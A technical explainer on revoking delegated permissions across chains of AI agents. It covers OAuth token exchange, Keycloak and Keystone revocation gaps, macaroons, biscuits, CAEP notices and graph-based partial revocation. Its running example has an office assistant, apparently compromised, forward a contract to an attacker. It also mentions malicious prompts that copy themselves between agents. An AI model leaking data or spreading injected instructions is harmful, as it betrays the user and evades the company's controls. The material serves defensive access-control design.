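Changing the tool list during a task can also make the model provider repeat work. Providers often store the processed beginning of a prompt to reuse on the next turn, and tool descriptions usually appear near the beginning. If one description changes, the provider may have to process everything after it again. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, advice from the developers of a general-purpose agent, recommends "Mask, Don't Remove". Masking leaves the description in place but prevents the model from selecting the tool.

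Masking the tool for sending mail, as well as refusing calls to it, would help Maria's assistant, especially in a system like AGENTCAP, where each refusal lowers the agent's trust score. The assistant should also be told briefly that the company has withdrawn sending, so that it can leave a draft for Maria instead of looking for another way to deliver the message.

### Keeping the approvals that still apply

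Withdrawing one permission may affect others that depend on it. The simplest response is to cancel every approval in the task and ask the user again, but this revokes more than necessary. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which approvals depend on which facts and instructions.

In one example, an agent is booking flights for two passengers, A and B, and the user changes B's travel date. The system cancels the choice of flight for B, because it depended on the old date, but leaves A's booking alone. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user set a limit of $100, the system asks the user only whether to raise the limit for B.

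The record is a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever depends on it. When something changes, the system updates:

```
affected items = changed items + everything that depends on them
```

Every other approval stays as it was. The user can also revoke an approval outright, and the same rule determines what else is revoked with it. Before the agent acts, the system checks that nothing the action depends on has changed since the last check.

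Wang and colleagues compared two ways of cancelling approvals, using three models on 50 simulated airline tasks, for 150 runs per method. When the system cancelled only the affected approvals, the models completed 108 runs without an unauthorized change, and 6 runs had one. When it cancelled all approvals after each change, they completed 98 without an unauthorized change, and 21 had one. One of the three models safely completed the same number either way, and differences of a few runs could be due to chance.

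A separate test without a live model measures the effect of starting over more directly. In each case, the system could obtain up to four missing approvals or pieces of information. It completed 91.7% of cases safely when it kept unaffected approvals and 37.5% when it cancelled everything. Neither method allowed an unsafe action, but cancelling everything used up the four answers on questions the user had already settled. Keeping old approvals without checking whether the facts had changed led to unsafe actions in 702 cases.

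The method depends on a correct list of dependencies, just as PORTICO depends on a correct contract. If the company forgets to record that a payment relies on an invoice, withdrawing approval for the invoice will leave the payment approved. Developers must recheck these links whenever they add a tool.

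## Tokens already exchanged or passed on

Maria's IT department can withdraw `mail.send` from the assistant, and the assistant's next token will leave it out. But the drafting agent got its own token through an earlier token exchange, and that token still lists `mail.read` and `mail.send`. South describes revocation along such chains as "largely unsolved", partly because OAuth doesn't require anyone to record which token came from which.

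### How the drafting agent keeps permission to send

Jones and colleagues define token exchange as a one-time event that does not create "a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". For example, the server may consider the old token's expiry time when it issues the new one, but the new token does not change if the client later renews the old one. They write that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but leave this to each implementation, token type or deployment, so a server that passes nothing on still follows the standard.

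For the office assistant, the sequence could be:

1. At 10:00, the assistant exchanges its token for one that allows reading and sending mail, and gives the new token to the drafting agent.
2. At 10:02, the assistant forwards the contract to the attacker.
3. At 10:03, the IT department withdraws `mail.send` from the assistant, cancels its token and lets it obtain a new one with four scopes.
4. At 10:04, the drafting agent sends a message. The mail service checks the signature, audience, expiry time and scope of the drafting agent's token, finds nothing wrong and delivers the message.

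The drafting agent's permission can last much longer if the exchange also produced a refresh token. Jones and colleagues expect this to be unusual when a client trades one temporary credential for another, but they allow it where the client must keep working after the original credential is no longer valid, for example while the user is offline. A refresh token issued for that purpose will also keep working after a revocation, unless the server checks whether one has occurred.

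Products differ in which exchanged tokens they revoke. According to Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange*, revoking an access token does not revoke an access token that another client obtained from it. The developers judged that tracking those chains would add too much overhead, so they tell administrators to keep access tokens short-lived. If the exchange produced a refresh token, Keycloak tries to revoke the whole chain, including tokens from later exchanges. It also cancels every other refresh token that the second client holds in the same user session. Revoking the assistant's token would therefore leave the drafting agent with `mail.send` in the first case, while in the second the agent would also lose `mail.read`, which it should keep.

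Cancelling the drafting agent's token separately may not work either. Red Hat's *Cannot revoke access token generated by Standard Token Exchange* describes a bug in Keycloak 26.4.0 where the revocation endpoint failed for access tokens that came from an exchange.

Exchanging a token can restore a permission that was removed. By default, a client that exchanges a token in Keycloak can request scopes that the original token did not have, if the administrator has made them available to that client. Suppose the assistant passes its new four-scope token, which lacks `mail.send`, to the drafting agent. If the drafting agent's own settings still include `mail.send`, it can exchange that token for one that allows sending. Keycloak has an optional policy, `downscope-assertion-grant-enforcer`, that limits the new token to the scopes of the old one. A company that relies on narrowing the assistant's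 token should turn this policy on.

### Recording where each token came from

To pass on a withdrawal, the authorization server needs to know each token's parent and the grant behind it. In a simplified format, its records for Maria might be:

```
token  parent  grant     holder            scopes
t1     -       maria-17  office-assistant  calendar.read mail.read

mail.send repo.write

invoices.pay
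t2     t1      maria-17  mail-drafter      mail.read mail.send
t3     t1      maria-17  invoice-agent     invoices.pay
t4     t2      maria-17  mail-scheduler    mail.send
```

The assistant has also handed invoice payments to a third agent, and the drafting agent uses a fourth to send scheduled messages. Each parent entry records a *delegation edge*, a single instance of one party passing authority to another.

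The shared grant identifier lets the server find all four tokens with one search. Auth0, a login service, uses grants this way. Its page *Revoke refresh tokens* explains that revoking a grant revokes every token issued under it. The company needs the parent entries to act on only part of the tree. If the drafting agent misbehaved, the company could withdraw sending from `t2` and `t4` without changing the assistant's access.

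An attacker may try to falsify the delegation records. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes chain splicing, an attack on token exchange reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised agent submits a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another. The server then issues a properly signed token that records a delegation chain that never happened, and a later search for descendants could miss it. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every delegation, which identifies the parent token, the child token and both agents, and lists the permissions passed on. The child token includes a reference to the receipt, so a verifier can trace the token back to Maria's approval.

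The company also needs a rule for what descendants lose. Some systems remove everything. In *xChk* (2026), an identity system for agents, deleting an agent also revokes all its descendants and their API keys. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend invalidating active tokens across the whole chain if monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour or an agent's reputation score drops suddenly. They also warn of malicious prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the next. If the IT department suspects that the assistant has passed such a prompt to its helpers, it is reasonable to stop all of them.

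The Chen and Su draft lets the sender choose how many levels a revocation reaches. For Maria's case, the most suitable rule is to remove only `mail.send` from every descendant. However, *VERA* (2026) would keep a descendant active if it also had authority from another source.

### Withdrawing one capability from every descendant

With these records, the server can withdraw permission to send as follows:

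1. It marks `mail.send` as withdrawn in the grant and refuses every new exchange or refresh that would include it. This has to come before the search, because otherwise an agent could obtain a new token while the search is running.
2. It finds the descendants of `t1`, starting with the tokens whose parent is `t1` and continuing until it finds no more. The result is `t2`, `t3` and `t4`.
3. It selects the tokens that allow sending, which are `t1`, `t2` and `t4`. It must also select any token with a broader scope that includes sending, such as `mail`.
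4. It narrows or replaces each one. If the mail service looks up tokens, the server can leave `mail.send` out of its replies. If the service checks only signatures, the server has to cancel the tokens and issue narrower ones. `t4` has no other permission, so it needs no replacement.
5. It notifies each service that accepts the cancelled tokens without looking them up.
6. It collects a confirmation from every service that it has begun refusing those tokens. If one service does not answer, the stale window there lasts until the latest expiry time among the tokens it accepts.

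The server usually can't send a replacement to an agent that has not asked for one. The assistant must refresh its token, and the drafting agent must make another exchange. Both may have a few requests refused first.

After the replacements, the records would be:

```
token  parent  grant     holder            scopes
t5     -       maria-17  office-assistant  calendar.read mail.read

repo.write invoices.pay
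t6     t5      maria-17  mail-drafter      mail.read
t3     t1      maria-17  invoice-agent     invoices.pay
```

The invoice agent never had permission to send, but its token's parent is now a cancelled token. If the payment service accepts a token only when all its ancestors are valid, the invoice agent stops paying invoices on the day they fall due. The server can avoid this by changing the parent of `t3` to `t5`, provided the parent's identifier is only in its database. If the identifier is inside the signed token, the server has to replace `t3` too. A better test looks at the capability instead of the whole token:

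```
allow capability c with token t only if
c is still active in t and in every ancestor of t
```

Under this rule, `t1` can lose `mail.send` without affecting `invoices.pay`, and the server can keep its record of `t1` as a parent even after cancelling the token.

In a similar procedure, Sweeney's draft requires the server to invalidate the specified token within one second and all its descendants within five, and to report how many tokens it revoked. At 5 calls a second, each descendant could make up to 25 more calls. These limits are requirements, not measured times. Revocation is easier here than in the steps above because agents never hold the credentials that outside services accept. A central server holds them and calls the services for the agents, so it can invalidate a token without notifying anyone. However, the revocation request identifies a token, not a capability, so the drafting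 agent would also lose read access and would need a new token.

Sweeney also recommends at most five levels of delegation, because the number of descendants can grow quickly. If every agent had three helpers, five levels would contain 363 descendants.

### Revoking chains of tokens in Keystone

Keystone, the identity service of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack, handled derived tokens long before AI agents used them. It lets a client use one token to obtain another for a particular project. At first, a derived token kept the exact expiry time of the original, so administrators could revoke the whole chain by that time. *Update revoke-ext* (Fainberg, 2014) replaced this method with two identifiers. Each token had its own `audit_id`, and all tokens descended from the same original shared an `audit_chain_id`, so an administrator could revoke either one token or the whole chain.

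OpenStack's *Incorrect Audit IDs in Keystone Fernet Tokens can result in revocation bypass* (2016) reports that tokens obtained from other tokens could carry incorrect audit IDs, so revoking a chain of tokens could miss some of them. Administrators could still revoke each token by its own identifier if they knew the token existed.

A user named Richard later reported, in *Revoking an unscoped token does not revoke all tokens*, that revoking a token left its derived tokens valid. Keystone's code had an option to revoke the whole chain of tokens, but nothing turned it on. In the 2017 discussion, Fainberg recalled that an earlier version had revoked whole chains and "broke OpenStack in a ton of ways". In that version, when users logged out of the web dashboard, Keystone revoked every token that had come from their login, and their long-running tasks failed. The developers closed the report without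 a fix, partly because they now preferred to revoke all of a user's tokens issued before a certain time.

Keystone's cascade caused over-revocation because it treated a logout as a withdrawal of everything the user had started. Removing the cascade then caused under-revocation. An agent system can avoid both errors if its cascade revokes only the withdrawn capability and it does not treat the end of Maria's browser session as a revocation.

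### Checking the original grant at every use

The company doesn't need to search for descendant tokens if the mail service checks Maria's grant before each action. The drafting agent's token would include the identifier `maria-17`, which the service would use to look up whether the grant still allows sending. After the withdrawal, the service would reject sending requests made with any token in the tree, including tokens the server failed to record. The server doesn't need to replace tokens or collect confirmations. Each call needs one lookup, however many agents the permission has passed through.

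This check can't tell apart agents under the same grant. If the company wants to stop the drafting agent from sending mail but let the assistant continue, the grant still includes `mail.send`, so the drafting agent passes. The service then has to check the delegation edges too. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes putting a reference to the parent in every token and having the service follow the references. The company can then revoke any branch, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. With 4 tokens in a chain and 5 calls a second, the service makes 20 checks a second instead of 5. If one server holds all the records, it can follow the chain itself and send a single reply.

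Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use this method in AGENTCAP. For every call, the software works back from the token the agent presents to the root, checking each step's signature and whether it has been revoked, without relying on earlier results. It also checks that each child token has no more authority than its parent, but it uses a copy of the parent's limits made at delegation. Tightening the parent's limits later would not narrow the child, so the company would have to revoke a step in the chain. Because each AGENTCAP token covers one action on one resource, revoking the token for sending does not break a chain for payments.

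Within one company, checking the grant at every use is probably simpler for sending mail and paying invoices. Propagating revocation is more useful for services that can't contact the authorization server on every call. A company can also do both, so that a descendant token missed by propagation still can't be used to send mail.

### Lifetimes along a chain

Short-lived tokens limit the stale window for one agent, but a chain can lengthen it. Suppose the server gives each exchanged token a fresh lifetime of 300 seconds and checks only that the old token is still valid, not that the grant still includes its scopes. Just before the assistant's token expires, the drafting agent exchanges it for a token that lasts another 300 seconds. The scheduling agent then does the same with the drafting agent's token. With *n* exchanges, a lifetime of *L* seconds and a notification delay of *d*, permission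 to send can last for:

```
d + (n + 1) × L
```

The table uses the same 2-second delay as before and assumes that each exchange happens at the last possible moment.

| Exchanges | Fresh lifetime each time | Every token capped at the first token's expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 302 seconds | 302 seconds |
| 1 | 602 seconds | 302 seconds |
| 2 | 902 seconds | 302 seconds |
| 5 | 1,802 seconds | 302 seconds |

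The number of exchanges can exceed the number of agents, because some servers let a client exchange its own token. OpenStack's *Various Keystone token expiration issues* (2012) describes how a user could stay logged in past the intended limit by creating a new token each time the old one was about to expire. The developers fixed this flaw in July 2012. OpenStack's *Extension of token validity through token chaining* (2012) reports that programmers had reintroduced it by November while restructuring the code for a new type of token.

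The remedy is to calculate each new token's expiry as:

```
new expiry = the earlier of (now + L) and (parent's expiry)
```

No token can outlast its parent, so none can outlast the first token in the chain. The assistant's helpers may therefore receive tokens that are about to expire. If the assistant exchanges a token with 10 seconds left, the drafting agent's token will last at most 10 seconds, so the assistant should refresh its own token before the exchange.

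Legant instead makes tokens expire no later than the grant behind them. If Maria's grant lasts a month, this does little to shorten the stale window after the company withdraws one capability.

Refusing new exchanges that include `mail.send` also stops the chain from growing, as long as every server that can exchange the token has been notified of the withdrawal. The cap is a safeguard in case one of them hasn't.

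Another approach is to make a descendant's credential depend on regular proofs that its parent is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a system, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which descendants stop working soon after the proofs stop. This limits how long they can outlive a revoked parent, but the proofs cover the parent as a whole. The assistant would still be active after losing `mail.send`, so its proofs would continue.

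### Deciding at each exchange

An authorization server can consult a policy decision service whenever an agent requests a derived token. The August draft *AuthZEN Binding for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Gazitt, 2026) specifies which queries to send. Jones and colleagues require the server to apply its policy before it issues a token but do not define that policy.

When the assistant requests a token for the drafting agent, the server's questions would look like this in shortened form:

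```
"resource": { "type": "audience", "id": "mail" },
"evaluations": [
  { "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "maria" },
    "action": { "name": "issue:access_token:token_exchange" } },
  { "subject": { "type": "client", "id": "mail-drafter" },
    "action": { "name": "issue:access_token:token_exchange" } },
  { "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "maria" },
    "action": { "name": "mail.read" } },
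  { "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "maria" },
    "action": { "name": "mail.send" } }
]
```

The server first checks with the decision service whether a token of this type may exist for Maria at the mail service, and whether the drafting agent may obtain it. If the service denies either, the server issues no token. Otherwise, it checks each scope. If the decision service allows `mail.read` but not `mail.send`, the server issues a token for reading only. If the server can't reach the decision service, it must not issue a token.

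The draft also covers an earlier permission that could undo a withdrawal. A token's `may_act` field can name a party that may act for the user. The server must not accept this field in place of a current decision, because the issuer set it when creating the token and the policy may have changed since.

The questions about scopes concern Maria, not her agents. If the company has barred only the assistant from sending mail, Maria may still send it, so a decision service that considers only the question will answer yes. Refusing the question about the drafting agent would block the whole exchange, including permission to read. The company can write a rule that also considers the context sent with the request, which can include the client's name and the agents already in the chain. But this context is advisory, and the rule works only if the server provides it. Removing `mail.send` from the grant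 is safer, because the server should not issue a scope that the grant no longer includes.

Gazitt has a different rule for transaction tokens, which are short-lived tokens for a chain of calls between programs. The server must request two decisions on each scope, one for the user and one for the program requesting the token, and both must be yes. That would let the company refuse `mail.send` to one agent without changing what Maria or her other agents may do.

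These decisions affect only new tokens, so a refusal at 10:03 does not change the token the drafting agent received at 10:00. Gazitt recommends capping the lifetime of an exchanged token at the remaining lifetime of the token it replaces. The authorization server has to apply this cap, because a decision service can set only a maximum lifetime and can't correct a server that ignores the old token's expiry.

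### Tokens narrowed without the issuer

With some token formats, the assistant can create a token for the drafting agent without contacting the authorization server. This saves a network request but leaves the server with no record of the new token. South finds no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of such tokens.

*Macaroons* are one such format. The issuer signs a macaroon with a secret key, using HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction by using the current code as the key for the next one:

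```
s0 = HMAC(secret key, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only the mail service")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only for mail-drafter")
```

The assistant passes on the restrictions and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. The drafting agent can add restrictions but can't remove any, because it can't calculate an earlier code from a later one. A service with the secret key recalculates the whole sequence and checks that it ends in the code it received.

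The service can also use that calculation to revoke descendants. It keeps a list of revoked codes and refuses any macaroon whose calculation produces one of them at any step. If the list contains `s2`, the service refuses the drafting agent's macaroon and everything derived from it, even if nobody knows how many copies exist. Two macaroons with the same parent and the same restrictions have the same code, so the assistant should include something unique, such as the recipient's name, if the company may want to revoke one without the other.

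*Biscuits* use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without being able to issue them. Each holder adds a signed block that may restrict the token further, and each block has its own revocation identifier. These identifiers are unique even if two tokens have the same contents. The drafting agent's biscuit might contain:

```
block 0  the assistant's five permissions       id 8f21
block 1  only reading and sending mail          id c47a
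```

If the mail service puts `c47a` on its list of revoked identifiers, it refuses the drafting agent's token and any tokens derived from it. Revoking `8f21` stops the assistant as well. Neither revocation can disable sending alone. A company could write its own rule for the mail service, such as "refuse `mail.send` if the token contains block `8f21`". That would stop the assistant and all its descendants from sending but still let them read. The company would have to get the rule to the mail service, but it would not have to find any of their tokens.

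The assistant can't withdraw sending by adding a restriction, because both agents could still use their older biscuits.

*AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents based partly on Biscuits, relies mainly on expiry. A new block can't add permissions, increase the budget or extend the expiry time, and by default a token may have at most three delegation blocks. *AIP* recommends tokens that last less than an hour over a revocation system, but an assistant that makes 5 calls a second could make 18,000 calls in an hour. The lifetimes it suggests for temporary helpers, typically a few minutes, are more suitable for sending mail.

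UCAN, another format for delegated tokens, does provide for revocation. Any agent that issued a delegation in a chain may revoke a delegation in that chain. Nobody can cancel a revocation, so services only add entries to their revocation lists and can exchange those entries in any order. If the IT department revoked sending by mistake, the drafting agent would need a new delegation.

South suggests limiting the number of uses. Such a limit also has to cover the whole chain. If the assistant's token allows 20 messages and the assistant creates two tokens for helpers that each allow 20, counting each token separately would let the helpers alone send 40 messages.

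### How seL4 tracks derived permissions

The operating system kernel seL4 handles the same problem on a single computer. Its programs use object-capabilities, the unforgeable references that Redell studied, but the kernel stores them. To share a reference, perhaps with fewer privileges, a program must have the kernel create a copy. The kernel can therefore record which reference each copy came from, in a structure called the capability derivation tree.

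When a program revokes a reference, the kernel keeps the original but deletes everything derived from it, including references that other programs passed on. Nobody has to search the programs' memory or wait for their cooperation, because no program has a copy outside the kernel's control.

This method finds every descendant, but it doesn't let the owner remove just one privilege from them. Suppose several programs have derived references that let them read and write a piece of memory, and the owner wants to stop the writing. The owner can revoke those references and then issue read-only ones, but the programs lose access to the memory in the meantime, as Maria's agents do while they replace their tokens.

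An authorization server has less control over tokens than a kernel has over capabilities, because an agent can copy a token and send it to another company. A gateway that keeps the real credentials, as in Sweeney's draft, is closer to seL4's design.

### Notices between organisations

Suppose another company runs the service that sends Maria's mail and has its own authorization server. That server accepts a token from Maria's company and issues its own in return. Under Gazitt's draft, each server applies its own organisation's policy, so the other company may keep issuing tokens for sending mail until it learns that the permission was withdrawn.

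The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such news, in which one system, the transmitter, sends signed notices of security events to another, the receiver. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced in September 2025 that the framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) had been approved as final specifications. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines event types that let a receiver reduce access during an active session.

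The CAEP event for changed token claims suits the withdrawal of one capability. It identifies a token and gives the new values of the fields that have changed. For the drafting agent, the main part of the notice could be:

```
"sub_id": {
  "format": "jwt_id",
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "jti": "t2"
},
"events": {
  "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/token-claims-change": {
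    "claims": { "scope": "mail.read" }
  }
}
```

The token itself does not change, so the receiving service has to store the new scope and use it whenever an agent presents `t2`. If the partner's server has exchanged `t2` for tokens of its own, the server also has to find those tokens in its records and withdraw the sending permission from each one, because Maria's company may not know they exist. The partner then needs to confirm that its services refuse sending requests made with any of these tokens.

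South also mentions OpenID Provider Commands, which let a login provider tell another service to end a user's session. Ending the session would stop the drafting agent, but it could also interrupt Maria's own work.

Support for the more precise event is uncertain. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets common requirements so that products from different suppliers can exchange notices. Its introduction gives session revocation and credential change as examples, and neither withdraws only one permission. The profile is also unfinished. In September 2026, the working group decided to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). Before Maria's company lets an agent use tokens at a partner, it should test whether the partner acts on a changed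 scope. If the partner does not, the company should issue tokens for that partner that last only a few minutes, and make sure the partner's own tokens expire no later.

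## When a capability comes from more than one source

In the examples so far, every agent got each permission from a single source. An agent that works for several others may get the same permission from more than one. Suppose the drafting agent also sends payment reminders from the company's shared invoices mailbox. Maria's assistant authorized it to do this, and so did a billing agent that works for the finance department. The drafting agent then passed the permission on to the scheduling agent:

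```
company         ->  assistant
company         ->  billing agent
assistant       ->  drafting agent
billing agent   ->  drafting agent
drafting agent  ->  scheduling agent
```

After the assistant forwards the contract, the IT department withdraws the permission that the assistant gave the drafting agent. The finance department still wants its reminders sent, and the billing agent's authorization still stands, so both the drafting agent and the scheduling agent should keep sending from this mailbox. A procedure that removes the permission from every descendant of the assistant would stop them both.

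### Partial revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the permissions designed for System R, an IBM research database. A user who creates a table can grant other users separate privileges on it, such as reading, inserting or deleting rows. With the *grant option*, a recipient may pass a privilege on. The `REVOKE` command can name individual privileges, so a user can lose the right to insert rows but still read them. Databases have had a command for partial revocation for 50 years, while OAuth still has no standard request for it.

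Griffiths and Wade define the correct result of a revocation as the permissions that would exist if the revoked grant had never happened. This makes the order of events important. Suppose the agents received permission to send at these times:

```
10  assistant       ->  drafting agent
20  drafting agent  ->  scheduling agent
30  billing agent   ->  drafting agent
```

Suppose the company grants the drafting agent a permission at time 10, the drafting agent passes it to the scheduling agent at time 20, and the billing agent grants the drafting agent the same permission at time 30. If the company revokes its grant, the scheduling agent loses the permission, because the drafting agent had no other source for it at time 20. The drafting agent keeps the permission because of the billing agent's grant. If the billing agent had made its grant at time 15, both agents would keep the permission.

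System R computes this result without replaying the whole history. It deletes the revoked grant and finds the earliest remaining grant that gives the same user the same privilege with the grant option. It then revokes every grant of that privilege that the user made before that remaining grant, and repeats the procedure for each recipient. The timestamps also prevent two users who granted each other a privilege from keeping it after its original source is gone.

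The original design mishandled repeated grants. If a user granted the same privilege to the same recipient twice, System R kept only the earlier time. Suppose the drafting agent authorizes the scheduling agent again at 40. System R does not record this second grant, so when the company revokes the assistant's grant, the system deletes the entry from 20 and the scheduling agent loses its permission, even though the grant at 40 would have been valid without the assistant's grant. A correction published in 1978 allows several separately timed grants between the same two users. Agents that often renew their permissions will create many repeated grants, so an authorization server should store each one.

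Sometimes the revoker wants the agents that got access from the recipient to lose it, even if the recipient has another source. Griffiths and Wade added optional labels for this purpose. If the assistant and the drafting agent both label their grants `L1`, revoking the assistant's grant also revokes the drafting agent's `L1` grant to the scheduling agent, even though the billing agent still authorizes the drafting agent.

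Tokens from a token exchange resemble labelled grants, because each one comes from a particular earlier token. If the scheduling agent's token came from the one the assistant supplied, a cascade will cancel it. The drafting agent can then use the billing agent's token to obtain a replacement, but the scheduling agent can't send reminders in the meantime.

Current databases still work in much the same way. According to PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* documentation, if users A and B have both granted a privilege to C, A can revoke only A's own grant, so C keeps the privilege. If C has passed a privilege on to another user, revoking it from C fails unless the command includes `CASCADE`. A similar rule would suit agents because the IT department would learn that other agents depend on a permission before removing it.

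Anyone revoking a privilege in PostgreSQL also has to look for broader grants. Revoking a privilege from one user has no effect if that user still has it through a group, and revoking access to one column has no effect if the user has access to the whole table.

### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

Revokers don't always want a revocation to cascade. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) describes an employee who gets promoted and no longer needs some old privileges. If the database also removes every grant the employee made to colleagues, someone has to issue those grants again. The paper therefore proposes a second kind of revocation that does not cascade.

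*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations by three choices, which give eight combinations. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) gives formal rules for them.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: who is affected? | *Local*: only the direct recipient. *Global*: also those who depend on the recipient. | Whether the scheduling agent can lose permission along with the drafting agent |
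| Dominance: what happens to grants from others? | *Weak*: they remain. *Strong*: those from parties that depend on the revoker go too. | Whether a helper of the assistant can keep the drafting agent authorized |
| Resilience: how does the system record the revocation? | *Delete*: it removes the grant. *Negative*: it adds a prohibition that makes the grant inactive. | Whether the company can restore the old permissions by lifting a prohibition |

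A local revocation would help if the company replaced Maria's assistant with a newer one. Under Cramer and colleagues' rules, the company would revoke the old assistant's permission and reissue the assistant's grants in the company's own name, so the drafting agent could keep working. After an attack, a global revocation is safer, because the company may not want to preserve anything that depended only on the assistant.

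Even a strong revocation by the assistant would not affect the billing agent's grant, because the billing agent gets its authority from the company independently. A prohibition might affect that grant, depending on the model. In the model Bertino and colleagues propose, a prohibition overrides every grant of the same permission, whoever made it. In the version Cramer and colleagues use, it directly blocks only grants made by the party that issued the prohibition. A company that wants to block the drafting agent's permission from one source needs to know which rule its software follows.

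### Finding the agents that lose their last source

*VERA* (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents) applies weak, global revocation to networks of agents that several organisations may run. A company names the delegation edge it wants to withdraw, and the system works out which agents lose authority.

A *root* is a party whose authority everyone accepts from the start, here the company. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegation edges leads to it from a root. If *G* is the graph and *e* is the edge to remove, the agents that should lose authority are:

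```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

Here `reach` means every agent reachable from a root, and the backslash means "except those in". The result is the set of agents that can be reached only through the withdrawn edge. The software can find them by searching the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it.

For the shared drafting agent, the calculation is:

```
edge removed:  assistant -> drafting agent

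reach before:  company, assistant, billing agent,
               drafting agent, scheduling agent
reach after:   company, assistant, billing agent,
               drafting agent, scheduling agent

lose authority:  nobody
```

A *tree cascade* removes the agent at the end of the edge and everything below it. Here it would over-revoke two agents, stopping both the drafting agent and the scheduling agent. A tree cascade is correct when every agent has only one parent, and some proposals for agent credentials record delegation this way.

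Now suppose there is no billing agent, and the drafting agent passes its permission to a delivery agent at another company:

```
company -> assistant -> drafting agent -> partner's delivery agent

edge removed:  assistant -> drafting agent

reach before:  company, assistant, drafting agent, delivery agent
reach after:   company, assistant

lose authority:  drafting agent, delivery agent
```

If Maria's company runs a cascade that covers only the agents in its own records, the cascade will stop the drafting agent but miss the delivery agent, so it under-revokes by one agent.

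The formula ignores the grant times that System R uses. In the earlier example, the drafting agent authorized the scheduling agent before receiving its own authorization from the billing agent. System R would revoke the drafting agent's grant to the scheduling agent, but VERA would keep it because a path from the company exists now.

System R deletes the old edges below a disconnected agent, but under VERA's definition, an edge that nobody revoked remains in the graph even if no path leads to it. So if the company later authorizes the drafting agent again under VERA, the scheduling agent regains its permission too. A company that doesn't want this should revoke the lower edges explicitly.

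### Withdrawing several edges at once

Suppose the finance department also loses confidence in the drafting agent, and the company withdraws both edges that lead to it. If two servers each handle one of these requests using the same original graph, they get:

```
remove assistant -> drafting agent only:      nobody loses authority
remove billing agent -> drafting agent only:  nobody loses authority

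combined list:  nobody
```

Each server correctly finds that the other edge keeps the drafting agent authorized. But with both edges gone, no path remains:

```
remove both edges:  drafting agent and scheduling agent lose authority
```

The correct calculation removes the whole set of edges, *R*, before the second search:

```
T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without R)
```

Handling the requests one at a time also works if the server updates the graph between them. After it removes the assistant's edge, a new search for the billing agent's edge finds both agents that should stop. The mistake comes from combining the results of two searches that both used the old graph.

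*VERA* tests how often this happens on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each. The researchers removed 39,991 sets of two to four edges leading to shared agents. Averaged across the graphs, combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases. It missed 0.24 agents on average and five at most. It follows from the definition that separate answers can miss an agent, but the percentage depends on the shape of the graphs and how the researchers chose the edges, so it isn't an estimate for real companies.

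### The calculation for one capability

A delegation edge may carry several permissions, and the surviving paths may not carry all of them. Suppose the billing agent authorized the drafting agent only to read the invoices mailbox:

```

read   send
company         ->  assistant           yes    yes
company         ->  billing agent       yes    no
assistant       ->  drafting agent      yes    yes
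billing agent   ->  drafting agent      yes    no
drafting agent  ->  scheduling agent    no     yes
```

If the company withdraws everything the assistant passed to the drafting agent, a search that ignores the two columns still finds a path through the billing agent, so no agent loses access. The drafting agent and the scheduling agent both keep sending, even though nobody who has permission to send authorizes them any longer.

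The company has to search the edges for each capability separately. If *G_c* contains only the edges that carry capability *c*, the formula becomes:

```
T_c(e) = reach(G_c) \ reach(G_c without e)
```

The drafting agent keeps its read permission because it still has a path through the billing agent in the graph for reading. It has no path in the graph for sending, so it and the scheduling agent lose permission to send.

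This also handles the original request to stop the assistant from sending while leaving its other permissions active. The company removes the edge from itself to the assistant, but only in the graph for sending. The assistant, the drafting agent and the scheduling agent lose permission to send from this mailbox. The graph for reading doesn't change, so the assistant, the billing agent and the drafting agent can still read the mailbox.

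*VERA* supports this kind of search because each delegation record names an organisation's account, a resource, an action and any constraints. The older models also treat privileges separately. Cramer and colleagues assume that rights to different combinations of action and object do not affect each other. If one right does affect another, the company has to account for that, for example by including a grant of the broad scope `mail` in both graphs.

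Limits on a permission are harder to handle. Suppose the assistant allowed the drafting agent to email anyone, while the billing agent allowed it to email only customers. After the assistant's edge is removed, the drafting agent should keep only the permission to email customers. A single graph for "send" can't represent this, so the company would need separate graphs for sending to customers and sending to everyone else.

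### What the authorization server has to remember

A list of current permissions isn't enough for any of these calculations. The drafting agent's entry looks the same whether one party or two authorized it to send from the invoices mailbox, and the difference matters only after a party withdraws its authorization.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this information can't be compressed away. With *N* agents and *r* capabilities, a system that never revokes anything needs about *rN* bits to record who holds what. A system that supports revocation may need about *rN²* bits, because each agent could have received each capability from any of the others or from the root. For 20 agents and five capabilities, that is about 2,000 bits instead of 100. Real records also contain names, times and signatures, but the total is still small for a database.

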